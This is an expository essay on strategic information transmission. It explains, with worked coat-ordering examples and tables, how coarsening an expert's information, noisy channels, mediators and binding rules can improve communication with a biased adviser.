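# Noisy channels, mediators and binding decision rules as alternatives to limiting what an expert knows

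## Advice from a biased expert and the four places to intervene

Strategic information transmission is the part of game theory that deals with advice when the expert and the decision-maker want slightly different actions. Economists have applied it to lobbyists, management consultants, financial advisers and legislatures. One of its more surprising results is that the decision-maker can gain by degrading information somewhere on its way to the decision. The decision-maker can keep the expert from learning too much, send the message through an unreliable channel, have a mediator blur it, or commit in advance to a fixed rule for acting on reports.

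A shop owner has to order winter coats but does not know how many will sell. The supplier's sales representative does know, having studied the region for years. The rep earns a commission, so he always wants the order to be about 100 coats more than the shop can sell, but no larger, because an owner left with too many unsold coats will not order next year. If demand is 400, the owner wants to order 400 and the rep wants 500. Their interests mostly agree, but the owner would be foolish to accept the rep's figure without question.

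The rep is the expert (or sender), and the owner is the decision-maker (or receiver). The bias, written b, is the constant gap between the actions they want.

### The game

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the model that most later work builds on. In its standard example, the state of the world, θ, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The expert learns θ and sends a message to the decision-maker, who can't observe θ and picks an action a after hearing the message. The decision-maker's loss is (a − θ)² and the expert's is (a − θ − b)². Both know b and the distribution of θ from the start, so the expert's only private information is θ itself. In the coat example, θ = 0 means no demand, θ = 1 means a demand of 1,000, and b = 1/10.

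"Loss" here means the decision-maker's expected squared error. A decision-maker who learns nothing does best by choosing 1/2, which gives a loss of 1/12, or about 0.0833.

The messages are cheap talk, meaning that they are free to send, bind no one and cannot be verified. Both parties also lack commitment, the ability to fix a rule in advance and keep to it even when breaking it would benefit them. The owner cannot credibly promise to follow the rep's figure, and the rep cannot credibly promise to follow a reporting policy chosen before seeing the market. Wolitzky (2024) uses these two missing promises to distinguish cheap talk from related problems in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides. The problem would become delegation if the owner could commit, or Bayesian persuasion if the rep could.

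An equilibrium consists of a message for each state, an action for each message, and a belief about the state after each message (Sobel 2007, *Cheap Talk*). In every state, the expert's message must be the best one available, given how the decision-maker will respond. Each action must be the best one given the decision-maker's belief. With squared losses, the best action is the average of the states that could have led to the message. Beliefs must follow by Bayes' rule from how the expert actually chooses messages.

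Full honesty fails this test. If the owner believes the rep's reports are exact, then when demand is 400 the rep can get the order of 500 by reporting 500. The owner knows about the bias and could subtract 100 from every report, but then the rep would add 200. Whatever the owner subtracts, the rep does best by adding that amount plus another 100, so no correction gives the owner the true demand.

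Honest reporting fails when the expert can gain from a small lie. Wolitzky gives an example with four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. In state 0, an honest report leads to an action 3/16 below the expert's ideal, while claiming 1/4 leads to one only 1/16 above it, so the expert lies. If the bias is below 1/8, the same lie overshoots the ideal by more than honesty falls short, so the expert tells the truth. With a continuum of states, some lie is always small enough to benefit the expert, so messages can carry information only if they are coarse enough to make the nearest available lie a big one.

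### How much gets through

In every equilibrium the expert in effect divides the range of states into intervals, or cells, and reveals only which cell the state is in. The number of cells is finite because any two actions the expert can bring about in equilibrium are at least b apart, and only finitely many actions with that spacing fit into the unit interval. To see why the actions are that far apart, let θ* be the state in which the expert is indifferent between two of them. The expert strictly prefers the lower action in every state below θ* and the higher action in every state above it. The lower action is therefore an average of states below θ*, and the higher action is an average of states above it, so θ* lies between the two actions. The expert's ideal action in that state, θ* + b, also lies between them, because otherwise the expert would not be indifferent.

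The indifferent states also fix where the cuts fall. Call the cuts 0 = θ₀ < θ₁ < … < θ_N = 1. After hearing cell i the decision-maker chooses its midpoint, aᵢ = (θᵢ₋₁ + θᵢ)/2. An expert sitting exactly on the cut θᵢ wants θᵢ + b and is indifferent between the neighbouring actions when that ideal lies halfway between them:

θᵢ + b = (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2

Substituting the midpoints and rearranging gives

θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ = (θᵢ − θᵢ₋₁) + 4b

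Each cell is longer than the one below it by 4b. An expert with an upward bias is always tempted to send the next message up, unless that message covers so wide a range that the resulting action would be higher than even the expert wants. Reports can therefore be precise at the low end, where they go against the expert's interest, but become less precise towards the top.

The lengths must add up to 1, so the first cell is (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N long. That length must be positive, so N cells are possible only when 2bN(N − 1) is below 1.

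With b = 1/10, an equilibrium can have two cells, since 0.4 is below 1, but not three, since 1.2 is above it. The first cell has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3, so the best equilibrium has the cells [0, 0.3) and [0.3, 1], with actions 0.15 and 0.65. As a check, an expert at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two actions. In the coat example, the rep says either "under 300" or "300 or more", and the owner orders 150 or 650.

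The state falls in a cell of length ℓ with probability ℓ, leaving a variance of ℓ²/12, so the cell adds ℓ³/12 to the loss. The total here is (0.027 + 0.343)/12 = 37/1200, or 0.0308. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) use the same case as their baseline in *Noisy talk* and get the same figure. Talk removes a little over 60% of the loss that would occur with no information.

For N cells the sum works out to

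loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is the loss from N equal cells, and the second is the extra loss from the cells being unequal. At b = 1/10 the two terms are 0.0208 and 0.0100, so about a third of the loss comes from the unequal cells and the rest from having only two messages. An intervention can help by allowing more cells or by making the existing ones more equal.

The best equilibrium gets worse quickly as the bias grows. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) computes the cell counts below for biases of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, using the same example. The lengths and losses follow from the formulas above.

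| Bias b | Most cells possible | Length of first cell | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013 | 0.0263 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.0308 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1.000 | 0.0833 |

An equilibrium with two cells requires b below 1/4. When b is 1/4 or more, cheap talk is useless, even though both the expert and the decision-maker want higher actions in higher states. Some of the devices can still extract some information when b is between 1/4 and 1/2. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) proves that when b is above 1/2, even a binding rule can do no better than ignore the report.

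These figures are for the best equilibrium, and there are always worse ones. Whenever N cells are possible, so is every smaller number, down to the babbling equilibrium, in which the expert's messages are unrelated to the state and the decision-maker ignores them. (*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repaired errors in the original existence proof, and the theorem still holds.) Crawford and Sobel justified focusing on the equilibrium with the most cells on the grounds that both parties prefer it before the expert sees the state.

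Later work added a test, which an equilibrium passes if an expert who sees the lowest possible state would not gain by proving it. Under babbling, the owner orders 500 coats. A rep who knows that demand is zero would like an order of 100, and so would rather prove it and get an order of 0. In the two-cell equilibrium, the order is 150. That is only 50 more than the rep wants, while an order of 0 would be 100 less, so the rep has no reason to prove that demand is zero. In the standard example, only the equilibrium with the most cells passes. That equilibrium seems a fair benchmark for judging the devices, and a demanding one, since it is the best that unaided talk can do.

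### Why both parties want the same thing in advance

The decision-maker always picks the average of the states that could lie behind a message. The expected squared error is therefore the variance of the state that remains after the message, averaged over messages. The same fact settles the expert's loss. Because the action is right on average, the expert never succeeds in pushing it upward on average, and simply bears the bias in full:

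expert's expected loss = decision-maker's loss + b²

At b = 1/10, the rep's expected loss is 0.0408 and the decision maker's is 0.0308. The difference, b², is the same in every equilibrium, so anything that lowers the remaining variance helps both equally. On average, the rep gains nothing by trying to sway the decision. If the two chose a way of communicating before the rep had looked at the market, they would agree on which was best.

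They might not agree afterwards. Suppose the rep finds that demand is 250 and so wants an order of 350. The two-cell equilibrium leads to an order of 150, which is 200 too few. An owner who had heard nothing would have ordered 500, only 150 too many, so this rep would have preferred to be ignored. The agreement holds for the average over states, before anyone knows the state. It also depends on the decision-maker being free to respond to what the message reveals.

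### Four places to degrade the information

The owner would do better if the rep truthfully reported which half of the range demand is in. With equal halves, the loss would be 0.0208. However, the rep has a reason to misreport. Suppose demand is 450 and the rep wants an order of 550. The two possible orders are 250 and 750, and 750 is nearer to 550, so the rep says "upper half" and the owner can't rely on the report. Each of the four devices changes either what the rep knows or what follows from a given report. They act at successive points as information about demand passes from the market to the order.

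The rep first has to find out a fact about the market. Coarsening acts at this stage, before anyone sends a message, by limiting how precisely the expert learns that fact. If the rep's survey shows only that demand is below 500, the rep expects 250, would like 350, and is content to report "lower half". This works only if the decision-maker controls the expert's sources, which means the owner must be able to choose the survey and the rep must have no other way of finding out. Wolitzky points to a 2010 paper by Ivanov on how best to choose the expert's information.

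Next the rep, knowing the exact figure, sends a message. With some probability ε, a noisy channel loses the message or replaces it with a random one. In the version Blume and colleagues analyse, the error rate does not depend on the message sent, and the decision-maker has to hedge because they cannot tell a stray message from a real one. The decision-maker needs to control the channel, including its error rate. There can be no noiseless channel alongside it, since a phone call to confirm the figure would put both parties back in the original game.

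A mediator intervenes after the expert sends the report. This third party hears the unaltered report in private and gives the decision-maker a non-binding recommendation, which may be random. The decision-maker must not see the report itself, and must find a mediator whom both sides trust to apply the agreed rule. Because the decision-maker can ignore the recommendation, the rule must produce only recommendations that the decision-maker would want to follow, knowing how the mediator arrives at them. Goltsman and colleagues call a rule incentive compatible when it meets this condition and also makes honest reporting the expert's best choice.

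The last link runs from report to action. Under arbitration the decision-maker is committed to a rule that turns each report into an action, and information is lost because the action does not make full use of it. The owner therefore has to be held to the rule. Suppose the owner has promised to order whatever the rep names, up to some ceiling. If the rep names 550, the owner can work out that demand is exactly 450 and would gain by ordering 450 instead. If the rep expects the owner to do that, the rep will not name 550 in the first place, and the promise is useless. A contract that a court will enforce would solve this problem, as would handing the decision over to someone else.

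A binding rule can achieve any result that a mediator can, since it can impose the recommendations that the decision-maker would have followed anyway. The reverse does not hold. Under binding rules, the owner and the rep also may no longer share the same ranking. Goltsman and colleagues note that a binding action need not equal the average of the states behind it. The order can therefore exceed expected demand on average, so the best rule for the owner need not be the best for the rep.

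## The case for limiting what the expert knows

In the coat example, a rep who knows demand exactly leaves the owner with a loss of 0.0308. A rep who knows only which fifth of the range contains demand can reduce the loss to 0.0033. An owner who can choose the rep's market survey should therefore choose a fairly vague one.

Fischer and Stocken (2001), in *Imperfect Information and Credible Communication*, found this pattern in a model they apply to equity analysts, who know more about a firm's value than investors do but have different interests. Investors learn the most when the analyst's own information is imperfect. In Ivanov's (2010) *Informational control and organizational design*, the decision-maker takes advantage of this by restricting the precision of the expert's information without learning its content, as when the owner picks the survey's questions but only the rep sees the answers.

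### Why a vaguer expert is more honest

Suppose the survey sorts demand into five equal ranges (under 200, 200 to 400, and so on). If the owner trusts the report, she orders the average for the reported range, which is 100, 300, 500, 700 or 900. A rep whose survey shows "under 200" expects demand of 100 and wants an order of 200. If he reports this honestly, the order is 100, which is 100 too few. Claiming the next range up would raise it to 300, which is 100 too many, so he gains nothing by lying.

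If he knew demand exactly, he would sometimes lie. At a demand of 190 he wants 290, so he would claim the next cell and get 300. At a demand of 10 he wants 110, so an order of 300 would be far too big. With only the survey, he can't tell these cases apart and has to send the same message in both. He can only exaggerate by a whole cell, which would help him at the top of the cell but hurt him too much at the bottom.

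The general condition takes two lines. If the average state in the expert's cell is m, his expected loss from an action a is

(a − m − b)² + the variance of the state within the cell

No message changes the variance, so he wants the action closest to m + b. Honesty gives m, which is b away. If the next cell's average is higher by d, claiming that cell gives an action d − b away. Honesty is at least as good when d − b ≥ b, or

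d ≥ 2b

The expert will report truthfully if neighbouring messages lie at least twice the bias apart. No other condition is needed, because a bigger exaggeration would overshoot the expert's preferred action by more, and understating would move the action away from it. *Coarse Information Design* (Lyu, Suen and Zhang, 2024) gives the same condition.

Ordinary cheap talk is more demanding because each cell must be 4b longer than the one below it. This requirement arises because the expert can know that the state lies exactly on a cut. Under the coarse survey the expert can't know that, so the cells can be equal in length.

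### How many cells fit

At b = 1/10, the averages must be at least 0.2 apart. Five cells of length 0.2 just meet this condition, and the loss is 5 × 0.2³/12 = 1/300, or 0.0033. The loss from talk with a fully informed expert is more than nine times as large.

A sixth message is impossible, because six averages at least 0.2 apart would have to run from 0 to 1. A message can have an average of exactly 0 only if the expert sends it in state 0 alone, and that state has probability zero. With five messages, equal cells are best, because for a given number of cells the sum of the cubed lengths is smallest when the lengths are equal. So 1/300 is the best this device can achieve.

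Here is what happens at b = 1/10 as the survey gets finer, with equal cells throughout and the best equilibrium in each case:

| What the expert knows | Does he report all of it? | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.0833 |
| Which half | Yes | 0.0208 |
| Which third | Yes | 0.0093 |
| Which quarter | Yes | 0.0052 |
| Which fifth | Yes | 0.0033 |
| Which sixth | No | 0.0139 |
| The exact state | No | 0.0308 |

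The loss quadruples when the survey becomes slightly more precise, placing the value in a sixth of the range instead of a fifth. The averages are then only 0.167 apart, so a rep who sees the lowest sixth would rather claim the second. The best he can credibly do is report which of three groups the value is in, where the groups contain one, two and three sixths.

When 1/(2b) is a whole number, exactly that many equal cells fit, and the loss is exactly b²/3. For small biases, the loss under ordinary cheap talk is roughly b/3, so coarsening reduces it by a factor of about 1/b. At b = 0.01, the expert can report 50 cells honestly, compared with 7 under ordinary cheap talk, and the loss is about a hundredth as large. Coarsening reduces the loss by the greatest proportion when the two parties nearly agree. It stops working above b = 1/4, because not even two cells can be far enough apart.

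The rep gains too. His expected loss is still the owner's plus b², so it drops from 0.0408 to 0.0133. *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (Arieli, 2024) finds that both sides can also benefit in other games, and opens with the example of an art dealer who may be unable to spot a fake.

Ivanov used limits on the expert's information to overturn a well-known result about organisations. Dessein had shown in 2002 that a decision-maker whose preferences are close enough to those of a perfectly informed expert does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice. In the standard example, an expert with full authority always chooses θ + b, which leaves the decision-maker with a loss of b². Handing over the decision no longer looks attractive when limiting what the expert knows reduces that loss to b²/3, though Ivanov adds that control over information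 and delegation can sometimes complement each other.

### Surveys that beat equal cells

Equal cells fit the range exactly only when 1/(2b) is a whole number. Other biases leave some slack, which a different survey may use better.

With a bias of 105 coats, the averages of five equal cells are slightly too close together, and four equal cells give a loss of 0.0052. Five unequal cells can reduce the loss to 0.0040. If their lengths are 160, 260, 160, 260 and 160 coats, their averages are 80, 290, 500, 710 and 920, each exactly 210 from the next. Unequal cells aren't always better, though. With a bias of 120 coats, the five lengths would have to be 40, 440, 40, 440 and 40, and four equal cells would give a much smaller loss.

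At a bias of 130 coats, it helps for the survey to make some mistakes. The best error-free division is into thirds, with a loss of 0.0093. Four cells can't work without errors, because the averages of adjacent cells must be at least 260 coats apart, and they differ by half the cells' combined length. The bottom two cells would have to cover at least 520 coats, and so would the top two, but the whole range is only 1,000. Suppose the survey reliably identifies demand below 220 and above 780. In between, it reports which half of the middle range demand is in, but gets this wrong one time in 28. Without the errors, the four averages would be 110, 360, 640 and 890, and the outer gaps of 250 would be too small. The errors move the middle two averages to 370 and 630, so every gap is 260 and the loss falls to 0.0069.

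Economists call a signaling scheme bi-pooling if a state in some interval can lead to either of two signals. Kreutzkamp (2022) shows that combining two bi-pooling schemes can always give the best solution to a cheap-talk problem, provided that only the average state matters to the parties. The paper also shows that dividing the range into plain intervals is not always optimal. Kreutzkamp assumes that information is costly for the expert, while Lou, working at the same time, reached a similar conclusion for free information.

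In this later work the expert, rather than the decision-maker, usually chooses what to learn, and does so in public. In the standard example, who chooses doesn't affect what is chosen, because both parties want the same thing before the survey. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (Lyu and Suen, 2022) allows the two parties' preferences to differ in any way, but has only two states and a finite list of actions. It shows that an expert who limits what he learns can still achieve every outcome of ordinary cheap talk, because he can arrange to learn only what he would have reported anyway. A well-chosen limit therefore never leaves him worse off, although learning more can.

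Letting the expert learn in stages can do better still. *Strategic Learning And Information Transmission* (Frug, 2014) describes a later scheme of Ivanov's in which the decision-maker controls two rounds of the expert's learning. The first round lumps together states that are far apart, and what the expert may learn in the second depends on an honest report about the first. The decision-maker ends up with full information, but the scheme requires even tighter control over the expert than a single survey does.

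### Who draws the cells

The case for coarsening is weak unless the owner sets the cells, the rep cannot refine them, and both know what the cells are. We have assumed all three so far.

Suppose the rep designs the survey in private. The owner expects it to split demand at 500 and plans to order 250 or 750. The rep prefers the larger order whenever demand is above 400, so he moves the split to 400. An owner who anticipates this would order 200 or 700, and the rep would then want the split at 350. The split settles at 300, which is the two-cell equilibrium of ordinary cheap talk. The gain from limiting what the rep knows disappears, even though he reports everything his survey tells him.

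Pei (2015), in *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, analyses this situation when the expert also has to pay for information. As long as the expert picks one survey for certain, he reports everything he learns, because he would not pay for a distinction he planned to hide. But he chooses the cells that suit him. When information is cheap, they get longer towards the top, as in ordinary talk. They can get shorter towards the top only when information is expensive enough to stop him from moving the cuts down. Frug points out that every equilibrium in an earlier version of Pei's paper is less informative than the best one in Crawford and Sobel's model. An expert who reports everything he learns can therefore be less useful than one who hides a good deal. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (2020), an earlier project on public choices of what to learn, also considers a hidden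 choice. It finds that informative advice is then possible only if it is possible with an expert who chooses to learn everything.

A public survey does not solve the problem if the rep can look further on his own. Suppose the official survey shows only which fifth of the range the figure falls in, and the owner believes this is all the rep knows, but the rep has secretly learned the exact figure. The rep can now pick whichever of the five orders is closest to what he wants. His expected loss falls from 0.0133 to 0.0053, while the owner's rises from 0.0033 to 0.0113. The owner's loss is still well below 0.0308, but only because he is mistaken. Once he realises what the rep knows, the two are back to ordinary cheap talk. I think this is the device's most serious weakness, since the rep has a strong reason to look and the owner may have no way to tell whether he has.

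Timing can sometimes replace supervision. In Frug's example, a patient is equally likely to be healthy, mildly ill or severely ill, and must decide how much to spend on treatment. The right amounts are 0, 1 and 2, respectively. The doctor agrees about healthy patients but wants ill ones to spend 1 more. A doctor who knows the diagnosis would report every mild illness as severe, so the patient can learn only whether he is ill.

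Now suppose the doctor starts out ignorant and has two tests, one for each level of illness, and each takes a day. The patient can't see which tests she runs, but will believe "severe" only if she says it on the first day. Her best plan is to test for severe illness first. If the result is negative, the patient is equally likely to be healthy or mildly ill. Claiming "severe" anyway would be ideal for her if he is mildly ill but would make him overspend by 2 if he is healthy, for an average loss of 2. Her average loss is only 1/2 if she waits for the second test and reports the result honestly. Testing for mild illness first doesn't help her, because she would learn of a severe illness too late to be believed. The patient therefore learns the exact diagnosis without controlling or observing what the doctor does.

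The method depends heavily on the healthy state, because the risk of treating a healthy patient keeps the doctor honest. Frug finds that without such a state, the method still reveals the high states but fails near the bottom of the range, where few lower states remain to deter a false alarm.

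## The case for an unreliable channel

Coarsening fails if the rep can secretly learn more than the survey tells him. A noisy channel avoids this problem because it interferes only with what he sends, so it works even when he knows everything.

The idea goes back to an example involving a carrier pigeon in Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook *Game Theory*. There are two equally likely states, A and B. The decision-maker has one action suited to each state and a third that is a compromise. In state A the expert wants the action for A. In state B he likes the compromise best, but he still prefers the action for A to the action for B.

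Suppose the pigeon always arrives, and the expert plans to send it only in state A. If no pigeon comes, the decision-maker concludes that the state is B and takes the action for B, which the expert likes least. The expert therefore sends the pigeon in state B too, so the decision-maker learns nothing from its arrival and chooses the compromise.

Now suppose that half of all pigeons get lost. When none arrives, the state is B with probability only 2/3, and the compromise is as good a choice as any. The expert can get the compromise in state B by sending nothing, so he has no reason to send a pigeon. In state A he does send one, hoping it will get through. A pigeon that arrives now proves that the state is A, and both parties do better on average. (This is not the only equilibrium, as *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007), a blog post about the pigeon, points out. The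 decision-maker can always ignore the bird.)

### Errors in the standard example

Blume and colleagues add errors to the standard example. The expert sends a number between 0 and 1. Whatever he sends, with probability ε the channel replaces it with a number drawn at random from the same range, and the decision-maker can't tell when this has happened.

The expert can't influence what happens after an error, so he picks the message whose action is closest to θ + b. As in ordinary talk, he reveals only which cell the state is in. But here any message might be an error, in which case it carries no information about the state, so the decision-maker moves her action towards 1/2. This raises her action after a low message, as the expert wants, but lowers it after a high one, which makes their disagreement worse.

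Blume and colleagues use what they call front-loading to get the benefit of the upward pull at the bottom without the downward pull at the top. An expert in the lowest cell picks at random from almost all the available numbers, while each of the other cells has a single number reserved for it. A random replacement has zero probability of matching a reserved number, so a reserved number is always genuine and every error looks like a message from the lowest cell.

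A channel that loses messages gives the same result. Experts in the lowest cell stay silent, and the others send a message naming their cell. If the decision-maker hears nothing, either the expert stayed silent or the message was lost. This version is easier to picture, so the coat example uses it from here on.

### Room for a third message

With a bias of 100 coats, ordinary talk allows only two messages. The owner orders 150 or 650, and her loss is 0.0308. Now let the channel lose one message in 126. Blume and colleagues show that the following is an equilibrium:

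| Demand | What the rep does | Order if nothing goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | Stays silent | 100 |
| 40 to 320 | Sends "medium" | 180 |
| 320 or more | Sends "high" | 660 |

The orders of 180 and 660 are the midpoints of their cells. The order of 100 is the average demand when the owner hears nothing. In 126 typical seasons, the channel fails once, and demand in such a season averages 500. In the other 125 seasons, demand is under 40 five times, and it averages 20 in those five. The owner therefore hears nothing in six seasons, and average demand over those six is (5 × 20 + 500)/6 = 100.

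Both cuts hold. A rep who sees demand of 40 wants an order of 140, halfway between 100 and 180. A rep who sees demand of 320 wants 420, halfway between 180 and 660.

If the channel never failed, the owner would take silence to mean demand under 40 and order 20. A rep with no demand wants 100, which is equally far from 20 and from 180, the order after "medium", so any rep with even slightly more demand would send "medium" instead of staying silent. Losing one message in 126 is enough to raise the order after silence from 20 to 100, so the reps with the lowest demand are content to say nothing.

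The owner's loss falls to 0.0300. Blume and colleagues split the change into three effects:

| Effect | Change in the owner's position |
|---|---|
| Strategic: the rep reveals more | +0.0028 |
| Direct: some messages go missing | −0.0004 |
| Distortion: the owner can't tell silence from loss | −0.0015 |

The strategic effect is what the owner would gain from having the new cells and a perfect channel, a combination that could not be an equilibrium. The direct effect is what she would lose if one message in 126 went missing and she knew when it happened. She doesn't know, so she orders 100 when she would otherwise have ordered 20 or 500. About five-sixths of the distortion comes from the rare seasons in which a message has gone missing and 500 would have been the better order.

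Before rounding, the net gain is 0.0008, or a little under 3% of the original loss. The rep gains the same amount, because his expected loss still exceeds the owner's by b².

The noise helps only if the owner and the rep use it to add a third message. Suppose they use only two, with low-demand reps staying silent and the rest sending "high", while the channel still loses one message in 126. The cut moves from 300 to about 309, and the owner's loss rises to 0.0313. Both parties are worse off because the noise causes errors without letting the rep convey any more information.

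### The best error rate

One in 126 is in fact the best error rate for this bias. To see why, write a₁ for the action that follows silence. The formula that Blume and colleagues derive for the loss under front-loading can be rearranged as

loss = b(1 − b)/3 + (a₁ − b)²/3

The first term does not depend on the noise. The second is zero when a₁ = b, the action that an expert in state 0 wants. The best error rate is therefore the one at which silence leads to exactly that action. In the coat example, a rep with no demand wants an order of 100 and gets it.

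The error rate that achieves this is

ε* = (1 − 2b(N − 1)²)(2bN² − 1) / [4N(N − 1)(1 − b − b²N(N − 1))]

where N, the number of cells, is 1/√(2b) rounded up to a whole number. At b = 1/10, N is 3 and ε* is 0.16/20.16, or 1/126. The remaining loss is b(1 − b)/3, and Goltsman and colleagues prove that no mediator can do better.

The rearranged formula also covers ordinary talk, with a₁ as the midpoint of the lowest cell. With N cells that midpoint is (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/(2N), which equals b exactly when

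b = 1/(2N²)

At these biases (1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on), talk without noise already gives the lowest expert his ideal order, and noise cannot help. With a bias of 125 coats, for example, the two cells meet at 250 and the lower order is 125, which is the lowest expert's ideal. At every other bias below 1/2, a small enough amount of noise lowers the loss.

| Bias b | Loss without noise | Best error rate ε* | Loss at ε* |
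|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0017 | 0.0128 |
| 0.08 | 0.0263 | 0.0075 | 0.0245 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0079 | 0.0300 |
| 0.125 | 0.0365 | 0 | 0.0365 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0625 | 0.0533 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.1000 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.1346 | 0.0700 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.1964 | 0.0800 |

Noise reduces the loss only slightly when the parties nearly agree. For biases up to 1/4, the lowest action in the best equilibrium of ordinary talk lies between 0 and 2b, so it is within b of the ideal. By the formula, noise can then reduce the loss by at most b²/3. At b = 0.04, the maximum reduction is about 0.0005, from a loss of 0.0132.

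Blume and colleagues note that noise can help both sides even when the loss grows only in proportion to the distance from the ideal action, so the effect does not depend entirely on the risk aversion that squared losses imply. Risk aversion does contribute, because a decision-maker who fears large errors moves her action further towards the middle after a doubtful message, which gives the expert less reason to exaggerate. They contrast this with a two-round conversation that Krishna and Morgan devised in 2004, which works only because the expert is averse to risk. The parties in that scheme generate the randomness themselves by sending each other random messages at the same time, and for biases below 1/8 it reaches the same loss of b(1 − b)/3.

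### Talk where there was none

The largest gains come when the bias is between 1/4 and 1/2, where ordinary talk conveys nothing at all.

If the rep's bias is 250 coats and the channel has no noise, a message meaning "almost no demand" would lead to an order near 0, and any other message to an order of about 500. A rep with no demand wants an order of 250, so he is indifferent between the two, and every other rep prefers the larger order, so no rep has a reason to send the low message.

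When messages can get lost, some reps with low demand choose to stay silent. If only reps with almost no demand did so, nearly every silence would be a lost message, and the owner would order slightly under 500 after silence and slightly over 500 after a message. A rep with very low demand wants about 250, so he prefers the smaller order and stays silent. As other reps with low demand do the same, silence becomes a stronger sign of low demand and the owner orders less after it, until the last rep to join is indifferent between staying silent and sending a message.

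At an error rate of one in ten, this happens at a demand of 167. The order is 250 after silence and 583 after a message. A rep with a demand of 167 wants 417, which is halfway between the two orders. The owner's loss falls by a quarter, from 0.0833 to 0.0625.

The argument holds whenever the lowest rep wants less than 500, which is the case for every bias below 1/2. Blume and colleagues show that in this range, any error rate above 0 and below 1 leaves both parties better off than ordinary talk does. They also find that noise permits some communication at biases slightly too large for ordinary talk, and this result extends well beyond the standard example. Outside that example, though, the decision-maker benefits but the expert may not.

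### How finely the noise must be tuned

At smaller biases there is much less room for error. The indifference conditions show how much, again with a bias of 100 coats.

Let t be the top of the silent cell. The other two cells share the remaining 1 − t, and the upper one must be 4b = 0.4 longer than the lower one, as in ordinary talk. The lower one therefore has length 0.3 − t/2, and its midpoint is

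a₂ = 0.15 + 0.75t

An expert at t wants t + 0.1, and this must lie halfway between a₁ and a₂. Solving for a₁ gives

a₁ = 0.05 + 1.25t

More noise makes silence a weaker sign of low demand, so a₁ rises, and t rises with it. The loss depends only on how far a₁ is from 0.1. In ordinary talk the lowest action is 0.15, which is 0.05 too high. The gain from noise is therefore gone once a₁ reaches 0.15, which happens at t = 0.08.

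It remains to find the error rate that produces this. Reps who choose silence now have demand under 80, with an average of 40. Average demand when the channel has failed is 500. For the overall average to be 150, a fraction 110/460 of all silences must come from failures, and 350/460 from reps with low demand. A deliberate silence has probability 0.08(1 − ε) and a failure has probability ε, so

ε/(1 − ε) = 0.08 × 110/350

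which gives ε = 0.0245, or about one message in 41.

| Error rate | Top of the silent cell | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (two cells) | – | 0.0308 |
| 0.004 | 0.025 | 0.0301 |
| 0.0079 (1 in 126) | 0.040 | 0.0300 |
| 0.02 | 0.071 | 0.0305 |
| 0.0245 | 0.080 | 0.0308 |
| 0.05 | 0.117 | 0.0331 |
| 0.10 | 0.161 | 0.0377 |

Half the best error rate still gives the owner most of the possible gain over a perfect channel. Three times the best rate removes almost all of that gain, and a 5% rate leaves her worse off than with a perfect channel, by nearly three times as much as she could have gained. An owner who is unsure of the rate should therefore aim low.

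The tolerable error rate varies considerably with the bias. For biases below 1/8, the front-loading equilibrium can improve on ordinary talk only at error rates up to about 4%, and the limit is zero at the biases where noise cannot help. At b = 0.2, the owner gains at any error rate up to 29%.

These limits apply to front-loading, and there may be better ways to use a very noisy channel. Blume and colleagues do not know the best equilibrium for an arbitrary bias and error rate, but they do find some strange ones. At b = 1/10 and an error rate of about 9.5%, for instance, one equilibrium has infinitely many cells, which get shorter as they approach zero. Its loss is 0.0311, much lower than with three front-loaded cells at this error rate but slightly higher than with two cells and a perfect channel.

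Both parties also have to know the error rate, because the noise helps only when the owner takes it into account and the rep knows that she does. An owner who doesn't know that messages can go missing will order 20 when she hears nothing, and a rep who expects this will send "medium" however low demand is.

### Messages that differ in reliability

So far every message has had the same error rate. Blume and colleagues also let the rate vary continuously from one message to another, which makes tuning much easier.

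Suppose the rep can choose among many couriers, some of whom lose one letter in five and others one in a thousand. The two parties don't need to adjust these rates. They can agree that a rep with medium or high demand uses couriers who lose about one letter in 126, with a different courier for each message, and that a letter sent by any other courier means low demand. If the available error rates include ε*, the owner's loss can come as close as she likes to b(1 − b)/3.

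If the rates do not include ε*, a few fairly reliable messages are enough to produce some gain. The rest can be nearly useless, since only reps in the lowest cell send them. The owner no longer has to set the noise level, but she and the rep now have to know how reliable each message is and agree on a rather peculiar code.

### Noise from an expert who may know nothing

An expert who is sometimes ignorant can have the same effect as a faulty channel. In *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024), the sender may know nothing about the state and care only about getting a high action or a low one. The decision-maker cannot tell whether the sender is informed. An ignorant sender who wants a low action always sends the low message, which makes that message less informative, just as silence is less informative when letters can be lost.

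If the bias is 200 coats and the rep is always informed, the cut is at 100, the orders are 50 and 550, and the owner's loss is 0.0608. Suppose instead that one rep in sixteen knows nothing and always reports low demand. The owner then raises her order after a low report to 200, which makes more of the informed reps willing to report low demand. The cut rises to 200, the higher order becomes 600, and the loss falls to 0.0533, which is the lowest loss possible with noise at this bias.

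If the ignorant reps report high demand instead, the owner lowers her order after a high report. Informed reps already think that order is too small for high demand, and the cut moves down slightly, to 97. The loss rises to 0.0630. Srivastava and colleagues prove that, with two messages, noise in the high message always hurts both the decision-maker and the informed expert, while noise in the low message may help them.

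This is a reason to doubt that noise already present in a channel will help. Ignorant salesmen presumably tend to report high demand, which is also what informed salesmen would like to report, and noise of that kind is harmful.

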